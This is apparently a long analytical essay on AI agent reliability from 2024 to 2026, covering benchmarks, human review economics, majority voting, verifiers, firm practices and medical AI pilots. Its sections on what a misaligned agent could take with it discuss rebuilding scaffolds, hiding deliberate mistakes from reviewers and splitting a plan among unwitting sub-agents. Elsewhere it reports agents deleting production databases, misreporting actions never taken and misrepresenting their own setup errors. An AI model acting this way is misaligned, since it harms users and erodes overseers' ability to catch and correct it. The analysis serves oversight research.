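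More general restraint is still rare. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents doing multi-stage analysis correctly decide to go ahead, divert or stop. Among tasks where they should have diverted, 11 of 13 agents had none on which they got every decision right in all three attempts, and the best agent did so on 11%. Restraint also doesn't always improve from one model to the next. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5, and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones.

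### Staying on task over long work

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long job eventually fills it. The scaffold can then have the model summarise the work so far, clear the window and start again from the summary, which OpenAI calls compaction. An agent can also keep notes in a file, such as its plan and decisions, and reread them later. Or it can give part of the job to a sub-agent, a second copy with an empty window that returns a short report.

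All of these methods lose information. If each summary has a 95% chance of keeping an important instruction, the instruction has about a 60% chance of surviving ten summaries. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), a report on complaints about OpenAI's coding agent Codex, confirmed that the agent performed worse the more often it summarised within one session. The Codex team changed the software to stop it summarising earlier summaries, and warned users to keep conversations short.

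Compaction has since become a selling point. OpenAI credits it with improving GPT-5.2-Codex's work on long projects. The method was developed for programming customers, but OpenAI said it also enabled GPT-5.3-Codex to make sustained, coherent progress in tests with professional hacking challenges.

An agent that escaped its scaffold could also rebuild this part easily, because the scaffold only needs to ask for a summary and start again. But it would have to write the details of a secret plan into its summaries, notes or instructions to sub-agents, where anyone with access could read them.

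### Where there is little to check against

All this training depends on a score. For example, developers could train an agent to rebuild a video game's source code from the finished program. The agent writes code, a compiler turns it into a program, and a simple comparison shows exactly which parts match the original. The agent gets a score within minutes, with partial credit for every matching part, and each old game provides thousands of new tasks.

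Training an agent to choose research directions would be slow, because a direction may take three months to show results. At that pace, 100 rounds of training would take 25 years, even if the developer ran thousands of projects at the same time. The results would also be hard to interpret, because a good idea can fail through bad luck or poor execution, and nobody sees what the rejected directions would have produced.

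Checks are imperfect even for simple tool use. *EnvFactory* (2026) notes that an agent can often complete a request correctly in several ways, for example by looking up the same records in a different order. Its reward therefore combines a comparison with a reference solution, a check of the final database and a penalty for long runs.

Agents can learn little from research tasks at which they rarely succeed, even if the tasks are scored automatically. In *ResearchGym* (2026), an agent had to improve on existing methods in AI research and did so on the main task in only 1 of 15 runs. At that rate, all eight attempts in a group would fail 58% of the time, and every attempt would use expensive computing time. Newer agents would probably do better, but the researchers had already chosen the problem and the measure of success, so the agent did not have to decide what was worth studying.

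As workarounds, developers can split a long job into short pieces that a program can check, give partial credit, or have another model judge the work, though using a judge risks teaching the agent to please it. Chen and colleagues found partial credit necessary because, without it, every attempt got the same score on 38% of their training tasks. These methods let developers train agents on more office work than Witkin's argument suggests, but they only partly work for tasks whose value emerges months later.

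### Complaints and by-products

Developers do some of this work in direct response to customer complaints. After users said in the autumn of 2025 that Codex had got worse, OpenAI made it easier to send reports and began sorting through more than 100 a day, Tibo wrote. Some users had seen the agent fail to edit a file and then delete and recreate it, which can lose the file if something interrupts the process. The team planned to train future models not to do this and, in the meantime, to have the software limit risky sequences of edits.

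More capable models did not automatically show more restraint. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user asked for, though it rarely did so. In the summer of 2026, developers reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted files and entire production databases. According to Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files*, Tibot Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, said this almost always happened when users had given the model full access without a sandbox or automatic review. By September, OpenAI described the next model, GPT-6 Astra, as significantly less likely to take destructive actions. Commercial pressure seems to have worked quickly on this failure, which customers could see.

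Error recovery looks more like a by-product of training agents on long tasks, which developers would do even if nobody complained about mistakes. Complaints and long-task training have both helped consistency less. Customers usually run a task once, so they see a wrong result but not the variation between runs, which may be one reason developers have put less effort into consistency.

Rabanser and colleagues infer a similar pattern from their measurements. Calibration and safety had improved noticeably across model generations, which they took as a sign that developers had deliberately trained for them, while consistency and the ability to tell successes from failures had improved little. OpenAI's account of its training supports this inference for safety. The inference is weaker for calibration, which generally improved with model size, so some of the gain may have come without deliberate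 training. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. The researchers suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs. If so, making models bigger will not by itself make them consistent, and developers will have to train for consistency.

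## Checks around the model as a substitute for reliability within it

Developers find some kinds of reliability hard to train. In the meantime, a firm can have a person approve an agent's work, run the agent several times and compare the answers, test the results, or make mistakes easy to undo. If these checks work well enough, premise 4, that the improvement lies in the model itself, is false. Whether people would also keep the protection that unreliability gives them depends on which checks a misaligned agent could still use when acting on its own.

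### What a reviewer is worth

An agent that gets 90% of $100 invoices right loses a firm $11 on each one if nobody checks the work and a mistake costs $1,000. Suppose a person now looks at every invoice before the money goes out. Checking costs v, the person catches a share d of the mistakes, and a caught mistake costs the firm only the value of the unfinished task. The average gain becomes:

gain with review = p × b − (1 − p) × (1 − d) × c − k − v

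If checking costs $20 and catches 90% of mistakes, one invoice in 100 goes out wrong, and the firm gains $59 per invoice. The table shows the gain at other success rates and for mistakes that cost ten times as much.

| Agent's success rate | $1,000 mistake, no review | $1,000 mistake, review | $10,000 mistake, no review | $10,000 mistake, review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −$11 | $59 | −$911 | −$31 |
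| 95% | $44 | $69 | −$406 | $24 |
| 99% | $88 | $77 | −$2 | $68 |
| 99.9% | $98 | $79 | $89 | $78 |

If each mistake costs a firm $1,000 and it has no reviewer, it would not use the 90% agent, so a 99% agent is worth $88 per invoice to it. With a reviewer, the firm already gains $59 per invoice from the 90% agent, and the 99% agent adds only $29. Cheap review therefore cuts what the developer could charge for the improvement by two-thirds.

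When a mistake costs $10,000, review at first has the opposite effect. The 90% agent loses money even with a reviewer, while the 99% agent earns $68 with one and nothing without one. Review gives the developer a reason to get from 90% to 99%, because it creates a market for an agent that can't yet work alone. Going from 99% to 99.9% is then worth $21 with review, compared with $89 without it.

A firm saves money by dropping human review once (1 − p) × d × c falls below v. That happens when the agent gets more than about 97.8% of invoices right if a mistake costs $1,000, or more than about 99.8% if a mistake costs $10,000.

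Some work is also expensive to check. Reviewing a legal opinion properly can take nearly as long as writing one. If a check cost $80, the firm with the 90% agent would lose money again.

### Asking several times

Running the agent again costs much less than hiring a reviewer. If each run is right 90% of the time and the runs fail independently, the majority answer is right 97.2% of the time with three runs and 99.1% with five. At $1 a run, the firm would earn about $86 per invoice with five runs, which is more than it would earn with a human reviewer and almost as much as with an agent that is right 99% of the time working alone.

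The tries do not fail independently, though. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) examines results from Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on 128 competition mathematics problems. Given enough tries, the model found the right answer at least once on 98% of the problems, but the majority answer was right on only about 43%. On many problems the model gave the same wrong answer more often than the right one, and adding more votes made that wrong answer more likely to win.

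Using different models helps less than one might hope. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three rival companies, judge which of two responses was better. Each was right about 92% of the time on 400 pairs. With independent errors, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time, but it managed 93.3%. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.56, and the researchers convert such a figure into an equivalent number of independent judges:

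effective number = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × correlation]

This comes to 1.4 for the three leading models and 3.5 for a panel of ten judges built from smaller open models, whose errors had a correlation of 0.21. Hossain and colleagues stress that the number measures how much independent evidence the panel supplies and doesn't predict its accuracy.

The problem may grow as models improve. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voting together scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.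 At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but it was sometimes outvoted.

### A million steps without a mistake

Voting can still be very effective on the right task. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier experiments, leading models that each had to produce the whole solution alone failed almost every time beyond five or six disks.

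The researchers, most of them at Cognizant AI Lab, split the task as finely as possible. Each call to the model covered a single move. The model received the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returned the next move and the new position. The software repeated the call until one answer was k votes ahead of any other, then passed that answer on. If a single answer is right with probability p and there is one competing wrong answer, then:

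chance that the vote picks the right move = 1 ÷ [1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k]

If a model gets 99% of moves right, voting would pick a wrong move about once in a million steps with a margin of k = 3 and once in 100 million with k = 4. The extra vote raises the chance of a flawless million-move run from about a third to 99%. The margin needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task a thousand times longer needs just a few more votes per step. The researchers used k = 3 and GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, and finished the puzzle without a mistake.

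They also threw away any answer that was very long or in the wrong format. About one in 1,000 short answers was wrong, compared with one in ten of the longest, so a long answer was a sign that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. Discarding these answers helped most on moves where several votes would otherwise have been wrong together.

Few jobs resemble this puzzle. The researchers put the winning strategy into every prompt, so the model only had to carry it out. Each call needed to know nothing about earlier moves beyond the current position of the disks. Each move had one right answer in a fixed format, so the software could count votes by exact match. Because the researchers knew all the right answers, they could measure the error rate in advance and set k accordingly. The moves were much alike, and errors rarely coincided. In two runs over the same 10,000 sampled moves, no move went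 wrong both times. Even so, one move in the full run took 18 rounds of voting, for no obvious reason.

Meyerson and colleagues distinguish executing a plan, which they tested, from inventing one, which they call insight and mostly left for later. They report promising early results on long multiplication, in which agents also voted on how to split up the problem. Running a company or a fraud would need many steps that nobody could list in advance. But any long stretch of a plan that resembles the puzzle, such as copying thousands of files in a set order, is no longer much of an obstacle.

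### Tests, judges and undo

A verifier is a test, a program or a second model that accepts or rejects an agent's output. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) distinguishes perfect verifiers, such as software that checks mathematical proofs, from imperfect ones, such as software tests and AI judges, which sometimes accept wrong answers. With a perfect verifier, an agent can simply try until something passes. With an imperfect one, more tries eventually stop helping. If the verifier accepts a share t of right answers and a share f of wrong ones, and the agent submits any answer that passes, Iyengar shows that its success rate can never exceed:

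ceiling = t × p ÷ [t × p + f × (1 − p)]

Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer and 10% of wrong ones, and an agent keeps trying until an answer is accepted. If the agent is right on half its tries, the accepted answer will be right 91% of the time. If it is right on only a tenth of its tries, that falls to 53%, because it gives the verifier more wrong answers to accept by mistake. Final accuracy therefore still depends on the agent's own reliability.

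A fixed set of tests also accepts a larger share of the wrong answers from better models. On a standard collection of short programming problems, the tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Presumably a stronger model makes subtler mistakes, and the tests catch only crude ones. When the check gave a score rather than a pass or fail, resetting the pass mark for each model removed the difference, but a firm has to know to do that each time it changes models.

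AI judges also share blind spots. In data that Iyengar analysed, a third of all the wrong mathematics answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges. Adding judges therefore did not improve accuracy in mathematics, though it added up to five percentage points on hard science questions. A strict judge can do harm too. When an agent had one attempt at fixing each of 492 real software bugs, screening the fixes with a second model cut the share of bugs fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the second model rejected good fixes.

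The other option is to make mistakes reversible. If a firm can restore yesterday's database for $50, a mistake that would have cost $1,000 costs $50, and the unreviewed 90% agent gains $84 per task. If the firm notices only half the mistakes in time to undo them, the gain is about $37. Replit relied partly on reversing mistakes after its agent deleted Lemkin's database.

Undoing works only on things the firm controls. Tian points out in *A Data-Driven Explanation* that nobody can process a refund four times and keep the best one. Tian, whose firm works with companies that build agents, adds that most of their tasks have no answer key to show which run was right. A check on the final result can also miss rules broken along the way. Tian cites an audit of a customer-service benchmark in which 27% to 78% of the successes, depending on the model, involved a broken rule, such as telling a customer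 about an action the agent never took.

### What firms do now

Most firms that use agents rely on human oversight and tight limits. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams with agents in production or pilot use and surveyed practitioners about 86 more agents between April and November 2025. Of the 60 who answered the question, 68% said their agent took at most ten steps before a person stepped in. Of the 31 who described how they evaluated their agent's work, 74% relied on people. Every interviewed team that used an AI judge also used human review. Typically, the judge rated its own confidence, and an expert reviewed the low-confidence cases and a random sample of the rest.

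Limits on what agents could access or change were just as important. Some agents could only read data, like one that investigated outages and wrote reports for engineers. Others worked in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, until their changes passed a set of rules. Sixteen of the 20 teams laid out the sequence of steps in advance and let the agent work freely only within each step. Only one let its agent explore without such a plan, and that agent worked in a sandbox.

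Reliability was still the practitioners' biggest problem, but Pan and colleagues found that they dealt with it by designing the system around the model. Most used a model as it came from the developer. Several found that a newer model could break a system built around an older one, and one team kept old models running for that reason. This is good evidence against premise 4 as a description of 2025. The exact percentages matter less than the pattern, because the respondents came largely from the researchers' own networks and the field changes a lot in a year.

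A more recent survey suggests that some firms have become warier. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports on an August survey of 140 people by the technology site VentureBeat. Among those whose organisations used autonomous agents, 42% expected to keep human approval of changes to live systems for the foreseeable future, up from 20% in July. Another 32% already let some agents make low-risk changes without approval. Of those who tested agents before release, 61% had in the past year seen an agent or other AI feature pass the tests and then fail in front of customers, which may be why they didn't want to rely on tests alone.

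A doubling in one month may overstate the real change, because the July and August surveys reached separate groups of people who had chosen to take part, and more of the August group had the final say over buying AI. Plumb points out that support for unreviewed changes also fell among those final decision-makers, from 88% to 61%. Even if the true shift was much smaller, the survey is evidence against the idea that firms are steadily giving up human approval.

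### What a misaligned agent could take with it

A read-only login, a bank's limit on payments and a rule that two people must sign all constrain an agent whatever its goals are. Other people run these checks, so the agent can't remove them by becoming better at its job. It would have to break in or deceive somebody. If firms get reliable results this way, they can use agents widely and keep much of the protection.

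Restricting an agent's access is a sturdier check than reviewing its work, because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem. A reviewer who catches 90% of accidental mistakes would probably catch a smaller share of deliberate ones, because an agent with something to hide can put it where the reviewer seldom looks. Frequent checkpoints still help. If a 100-step plan has a human checkpoint every ten steps, and each reviewer has a 20% chance of noticing something odd, the plan gets past all ten about 11% of the time. An AI reviewer gives less assurance if it is a copy of the same model, because it could share the agent's goal as well as its blind spots.

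The scaffold around a model, which handles retries, notes, voting and the splitting of long tasks, is fairly simple software. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 17 had written their own, partly because the basic loop of an agent is simple to build. A coding agent could do the same. It would need access to a model and enough computing power to run it several times per step, but writing the code would take little time.

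Premise 4 is therefore too narrow. The protection can also disappear if the improvement is in something outside the model that the agent can copy. An agent that gets 99.9% of steps right would almost never complete a 10,000-step plan alone. With the voting scheme used for the Towers of Hanoi, it would almost certainly succeed, provided that the steps are as well defined as the puzzle's moves and the errors are as independent.

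That proviso excludes a lot. A customer's test suite checks only the customer's software and wouldn't help an agent hide from a security team. An agent that left its job could rebuild the scaffold but would still lack the verifiers, so it would lose much more reliability than a comparison of the scaffolds alone would suggest.

Meyerson and colleagues argue that splitting work into small pieces among many agents makes AI safer, because each agent sees little, can do little and is easy to audit, and because collusion is harder among many separate agents. This holds when people do the splitting. If a misaligned agent did it, the small agents would carry out their steps without knowing the plan's purpose, so even well-behaved models might help with a plan they would have refused if they had seen all of it.

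### How long people will keep checking

The review formula implies that firms will drop the reviewer once the agent is good enough. The firm with $1,000 mistakes would do so when its agent is 97.8% reliable. At 99%, dropping the reviewer saves it $11 per invoice, or $110,000 a year on 10,000 invoices. A cheaper AI reviewer could replace the person sooner. With an AI reviewer that costs $1 and catches 75% of mistakes, the firm with the 90% agent would earn $63 per invoice, compared with $59 with a person who catches 90%. It would also let through two and a half times as many mistakes.

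Reviewer fatigue also makes review less worthwhile. If the reviewer's catch rate falls from 90% to 50%, the gain from review falls from $59 to $19, and review stops being worthwhile once the agent reaches 96%. The firm may not notice the decline, because a careless approval looks the same as a careful one unless someone plants mistakes to test the reviewer. A more reliable agent probably makes reviewers less careful, since someone who finds a mistake in every tenth invoice has much more reason to keep reading than someone who finds one in every thousand.

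Utah has set a schedule for this kind of loosening. In October 2026 Nolla Health began a state-approved pilot in which an AI prescribes acne treatments. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes its three stages. For the first 100 patients, two doctors independently approve each prescription before the patient gets it. For up to 500 more patients, the AI prescribes directly and a doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least once a week. In the third stage, doctors review a 10% sample each month, plus every case that involved a side effect or that the AI passed to a person. Moving to the next stage requires 95% agreement with the doctors, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

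These thresholds are low for anything dangerous. An AI that seriously harmed three patients in 100 would still have about a 5% chance of seriously harming none of its first 100 patients, and one that seriously harmed six in 1,000 would have about the same chance of seriously harming none of its first 500. Acne creams rarely cause serious harm, which is one reason the company started with them. The contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), also bars Nolla from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm its AI causes, so the company bears more of the cost of its mistakes than most sellers of AI.

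An earlier Utah pilot shows that a schedule for relaxing checks can slip. Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions, and doctors were to check the first 250 patients in real time, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Seven months in, every decision still needed a doctor's approval, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported in August. Doctors had agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew. They thought it too cautious in 31% of the cases it declined and referred to them, and one of the company's chief executives said the company could tune the system to approve more. In April, the state's medical licensing board had demanded that the pilot stop, in a letter that 11 of its 14 members signed, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response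 to Board Concerns* (2026).

Pan and colleagues think human checkpoints may last as a deliberate feature of agent systems, not just as a stopgap. Utah's example makes this plausible for medicine, because a licensing board there can object and a state office must approve before review is loosened. In most software companies, the decision is made by a manager who can see what review costs but can't easily see what it prevents. Coding agents are also the cheapest for firms to test, so they will probably lose their human checkpoints first. They already work inside the systems that would be most useful to a misaligned agent.

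## How far reliability has improved, 2024 to 2026

Premise 3 requires developers' work on reliability to succeed, and the measurements seem to conflict on whether it has. When researchers ran agents on the same tasks several times, models from mid-2026 were only slightly more reliable than those from early 2024. Over nearly the same period, the longest software tasks that the best model could finish four times out of five went from taking a person about half a minute to taking about three hours. But when companies gave agents the tasks that their own staff do, the agents did far worse than expected from the software benchmarks.

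These results can all be right. Agents now do many more tasks dependably, mostly ones that a program can check. They have not become much more consistent on tasks they can do only some of the time, and they are still weak at work that needs judgement.

### The same tasks, five times each

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that require a general assistant to browse the web, handle files and reason over several steps. τ-bench simulates a customer-service desk, and the researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24.

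Each model attempted each task five times. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero where they could. The remaining differences between runs came from sources such as rounding errors and server load.

Over the 24 months, overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench but hardly at all on GAIA, even among the newest models. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's customer service tasks are more structured and so leave fewer ways to go wrong, though the difficulty of the benchmarks or the testing method may also have contributed. The three companies' models had similar scores, so no developer had found a solution that the others lacked.

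Outcome consistency stayed low for every model. Agents usually chose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order, and the amount of computing they used varied widely, especially on GAIA. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were generally more reliable than other models, but their reliability had improved less than their accuracy.

Newer models were better at stating a confidence that matched their success rate, and Claude models did this best. Newer models were also generally better at telling their own successes from their failures on τ-bench, but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent did worse than their predecessors. A firm that used one of those recent models for open-ended research might know roughly how many answers were wrong without knowing which.

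Agents improved most clearly at obeying rules. On τ-bench, they had to check customers' identities, refuse unauthorised changes, charge the correct amounts and resist customers who tried to persuade them to bypass the airline's policy. The newest models broke these rules much less often than older ones, and serious breaches were rare. Wrong charges and refunds were still the most common breach for every model.

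The faulty τ-bench tasks made agents look more overconfident than they were, because the answer key marked some correct solutions as wrong. Leaving these tasks out improved nearly every agent's predictability and safety scores but did not reliably improve consistency, so bad answer keys are unlikely to be why consistency stayed low.

Low consistency is also less discouraging than it sounds, because the score ignores how many tasks an agent can do. Suppose an older model always solves 40 tasks out of 100, never solves another 40, and has an even chance on the remaining 20. Over many runs, its outcome consistency is 0.8. A newer model always solves 70, never solves 10, and has an even chance on the same number, 20. Its consistency is also 0.8, but a buyer can now depend on it for 70 tasks instead of 40. The definition of the score implies a general rule:

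chance of two successes in a row = success rate − (1 − outcome consistency) ÷ 4

If consistency stays at 0.8, the chance of two successes in a row is always five percentage points below the success rate, so it rises from 45% to 75% when the success rate rises from 50% to 80%. A buyer therefore gains a great deal from rising accuracy even if consistency does not change. But the share of work on which the agent might either succeed or fail does not shrink, and a buyer who cannot identify that work in advance still has to check everything.

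Rabanser and colleagues list several limits of their study. They used two benchmarks, which cover a small part of what agents do, and ran each with a single scaffold, so another scaffold could give different results. A language model judged the rule violations and may have made mistakes. Someone else could reasonably choose other metrics or combine them differently. Setting the temperature to zero may overstate the agents' reliability in practice, since some models are most accurate at higher settings. The small number of τ-bench tasks also adds noise, because one task changing from consistent failure to an even chance of success can lower a model's outcome consistency by almost 0.04.

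### Longer software tasks

METR's time horizons show much greater improvement, with both the 50% and 80% horizons growing several hundredfold in a little over two years. Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, had a 50% horizon of about four minutes and an 80% horizon of 29 seconds. In August 2025 GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. The previous best 80% horizon was 20 minutes. By May 2026 METR had measured an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 17.4 hours and 3.1 hours respectively, according to Metavert.

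The growth also sped up. In March 2025, METR first estimated that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. That August, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. Greenblatt had thought that a large increase in reinforcement learning might bring an eight-hour horizon by then, and concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than before, with no very large jump. When METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before (METR, 2026).

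Cotra had estimated from the long-run trend that the best 50% horizon would be somewhat under 20 hours at the end of 2026, and her own median forecast was 24 hours. Mythos Preview came close to the trend estimate with more than seven months of the year left.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for errors in the human completion times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons were much less certain. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, the times for those tasks would be too short, and the doubling time could be wrong too. Checking for this bias would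 require data that METR has not released.

The tasks had also become too easy for the best models. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which Cotra attributed to a nearly saturated benchmark. In April, Lee warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that METR's chart might soon be obsolete. The early growth may also overstate progress, because in 2024 and early 2025 the best models were advancing through tasks of under 30 minutes, a range in which Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely rises with task length.

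It is more useful for a buyer to know how far the 80% horizon trails the 50% one. GPT-5 could do tasks of a little over two hours half the time, and about nine months later Mythos Preview could do slightly longer ones 80% of the time. By this measure, the lag is less than a year. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon was about 0.12 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.18 for both GPT-5 and Mythos Preview, so the two have grown at roughly the same rate and the 80% horizon is still much shorter.

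METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% trends are alike. But both trends come from one fitted curve. That curve would put Mythos Preview's 99% horizon at only three or four minutes, and it fits badly at that length. In a LessWrong discussion, *Bayesians are updating too much on AI capability speed*, one commenter argued that Claude models had progressed mainly by losing less accuracy as tasks got longer, while doing slightly worse on the shortest tasks. If so, these models were improving fastest on long tasks that few firms would hand over unsupervised, and hardly at all on the short tasks that firms could automate now.

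On November 20, METR released new measurements of abilities that matter for AI research and development, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and open-ended tasks that no program can mark. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at judgement than at coding.

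In one of the new tasks, models designed an evaluation of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful. But designs from newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier models had been clearly below it. The two verdicts are hard to reconcile, unless a design can be acceptable work without being one that METR would use. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

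The improvement over the year is the better news for developers, but it is hard to turn into a trend, and Matt Putz of METR expects this to remain true of work that is hard to verify. A marker can compare two designs, but nobody can measure the difference between them in hours of work, the way they can measure a bug fix.

### Tasks from real jobs

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports how well AI agents did five kinds of task from the work of staff at the research group Epoch AI, including graphic design and planning research projects. The researchers graded each result against a list of everything Epoch would require from an employee. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. The researchers count this as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every result if an employee had handed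 it in.

A rubric score makes an agent look closer to completing a task than it is. Suppose a task has ten requirements and an agent meets each with the same probability, independently of the others. At 65% per requirement, it meets all ten about 1% of the time. At 82%, it meets them all about 14% of the time, and at 93%, about half the time. The number of tasks an agent completes to Epoch's standard could therefore stay near zero for a long time while the agent steadily improves, and then rise quickly.

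The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the text budget too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. An employee might make the same mistake, but would be expected to ask why a fifth of the runs were blank. Agents recover badly from mistakes like this one, where no error message shows that their own setup is at fault.

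In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including two new releases. None met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models matched a contractor's work analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better work by people. An agent with that last habit would be a poor judge of when to ask for help, much like the models on GAIA that could not tell which of their answers were wrong.

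Epoch's method makes AI look worse in one respect, because it drops tasks once models can do them. When Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable basic chart in one try most of the time, Epoch removed that task from the collection and partly automated the step in its own work. No model met the standard on any task in the collection, but that could be true even if Epoch were handing its work over to AI piece by piece.

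### Inside OpenAI and Google

OpenAI and Google have published figures on how well their models do on internal tasks. OpenAI found that its models did worse on work employees had assigned them than on the tasks in METR's original suite, which are easier and simpler to check. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compared both companies' figures with what the benchmarks would predict.

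METR had not published horizons for the newest models, so Naam used estimates. Forecasters have estimated the horizon METR would find from a model's score on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. At 80% success, the estimates for OpenAI's and Google's own models were 33 and 41 times as long as the horizons the companies reported from real work. The estimate for the best model of any company on September 1 was 26.7 hours, which Naam calculated was 133 times OpenAI's reported figure and 177 times Google's. The companies' reported 80% horizons were therefore about 12 and 9 minutes.

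Naam also found that the gap was growing, because from June to October OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the METR trend or the *AI 2027* scenario predicted. The scenario had already overestimated progress. After GPT-5's release, a reader of tdo's post pointed out that *AI 2027*'s faster curve put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, but METR measured 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November.

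One of the three objections Naam answers about his comparison is that Epoch's index may be the wrong basis for estimating a horizon. This objection has some force, because an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours implies a 50% horizon of several days, far beyond METR's 16-hour limit. But there is a gap even without the index. For GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from before the period Naam examined, METR measured an 80% horizon of 54 minutes. That is four or five times OpenAI's internal figure of 12 minutes. The benchmark overstates performance on real work, though perhaps by less than a factor of 33.

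Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of its rivals. That could explain part of the gap of 133 or 177 times, which compares results from one company's workplace with those of the best model from any company. It can't explain the gaps of 33 and 41 times, which compare each company's models with themselves. Nobody outside Anthropic can determine how well its models do on its own work because, as Naam complains, the company has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's.

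The most interesting objection is that some tasks are impossible. Suppose nobody could do 15% of the tasks employees hand over, perhaps because a file is missing or the request makes no sense. The model then has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On a curve like METR's, this alone would make the 80% horizon four to six times shorter. That could explain much of the difference, and would mean the models are better than the figures imply. But a firm that buys an agent also has missing files and confused requests, and it would want the agent to notice them and say so, which is part of reliability.

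Employees' choices could distort the growth rate as well. Employees who find that an agent handles simple requests may start giving it harder ones of the same length, so its measured horizon could stay flat while it does more useful work. METR avoids this problem by using a fixed set of tasks.

### Which gaps are closing

METR attributes the gap between its benchmark and real work to its tasks being cleaner. They come with clear instructions and a test of success, and none involves a conversation with a person over several turns. METR also measures how long tasks take skilled newcomers, who need longer than people who already know the project. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests, which code can pass even if a colleague would send it back.

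This suggests a pattern in what has improved.

| Ability | Change since 2024 | Can a program score it quickly? |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing long software tasks | Very large | Yes |
| Obeying explicit rules | Large | Often |
| Stating a confidence that matches the success rate | Clear | Yes, if the answers are known |
| Telling its own successes from failures | Better in customer service, not on open-ended tasks | Yes, if the answers are known |
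| Getting the same result on every run | Small | Yes, by repeating the task |
| Judgement in research and design | Real but hard to measure, from a low base | No |

The largest gains in the table came where a program can mark the work, and the weakest results came where only an expert can. Buyers would pay for every ability listed, so demand alone can't explain why some improved so much more than others. Ease of scoring explains it better and fits how developers train agents, so commercial pressure has worked mostly where the training signal was already good.

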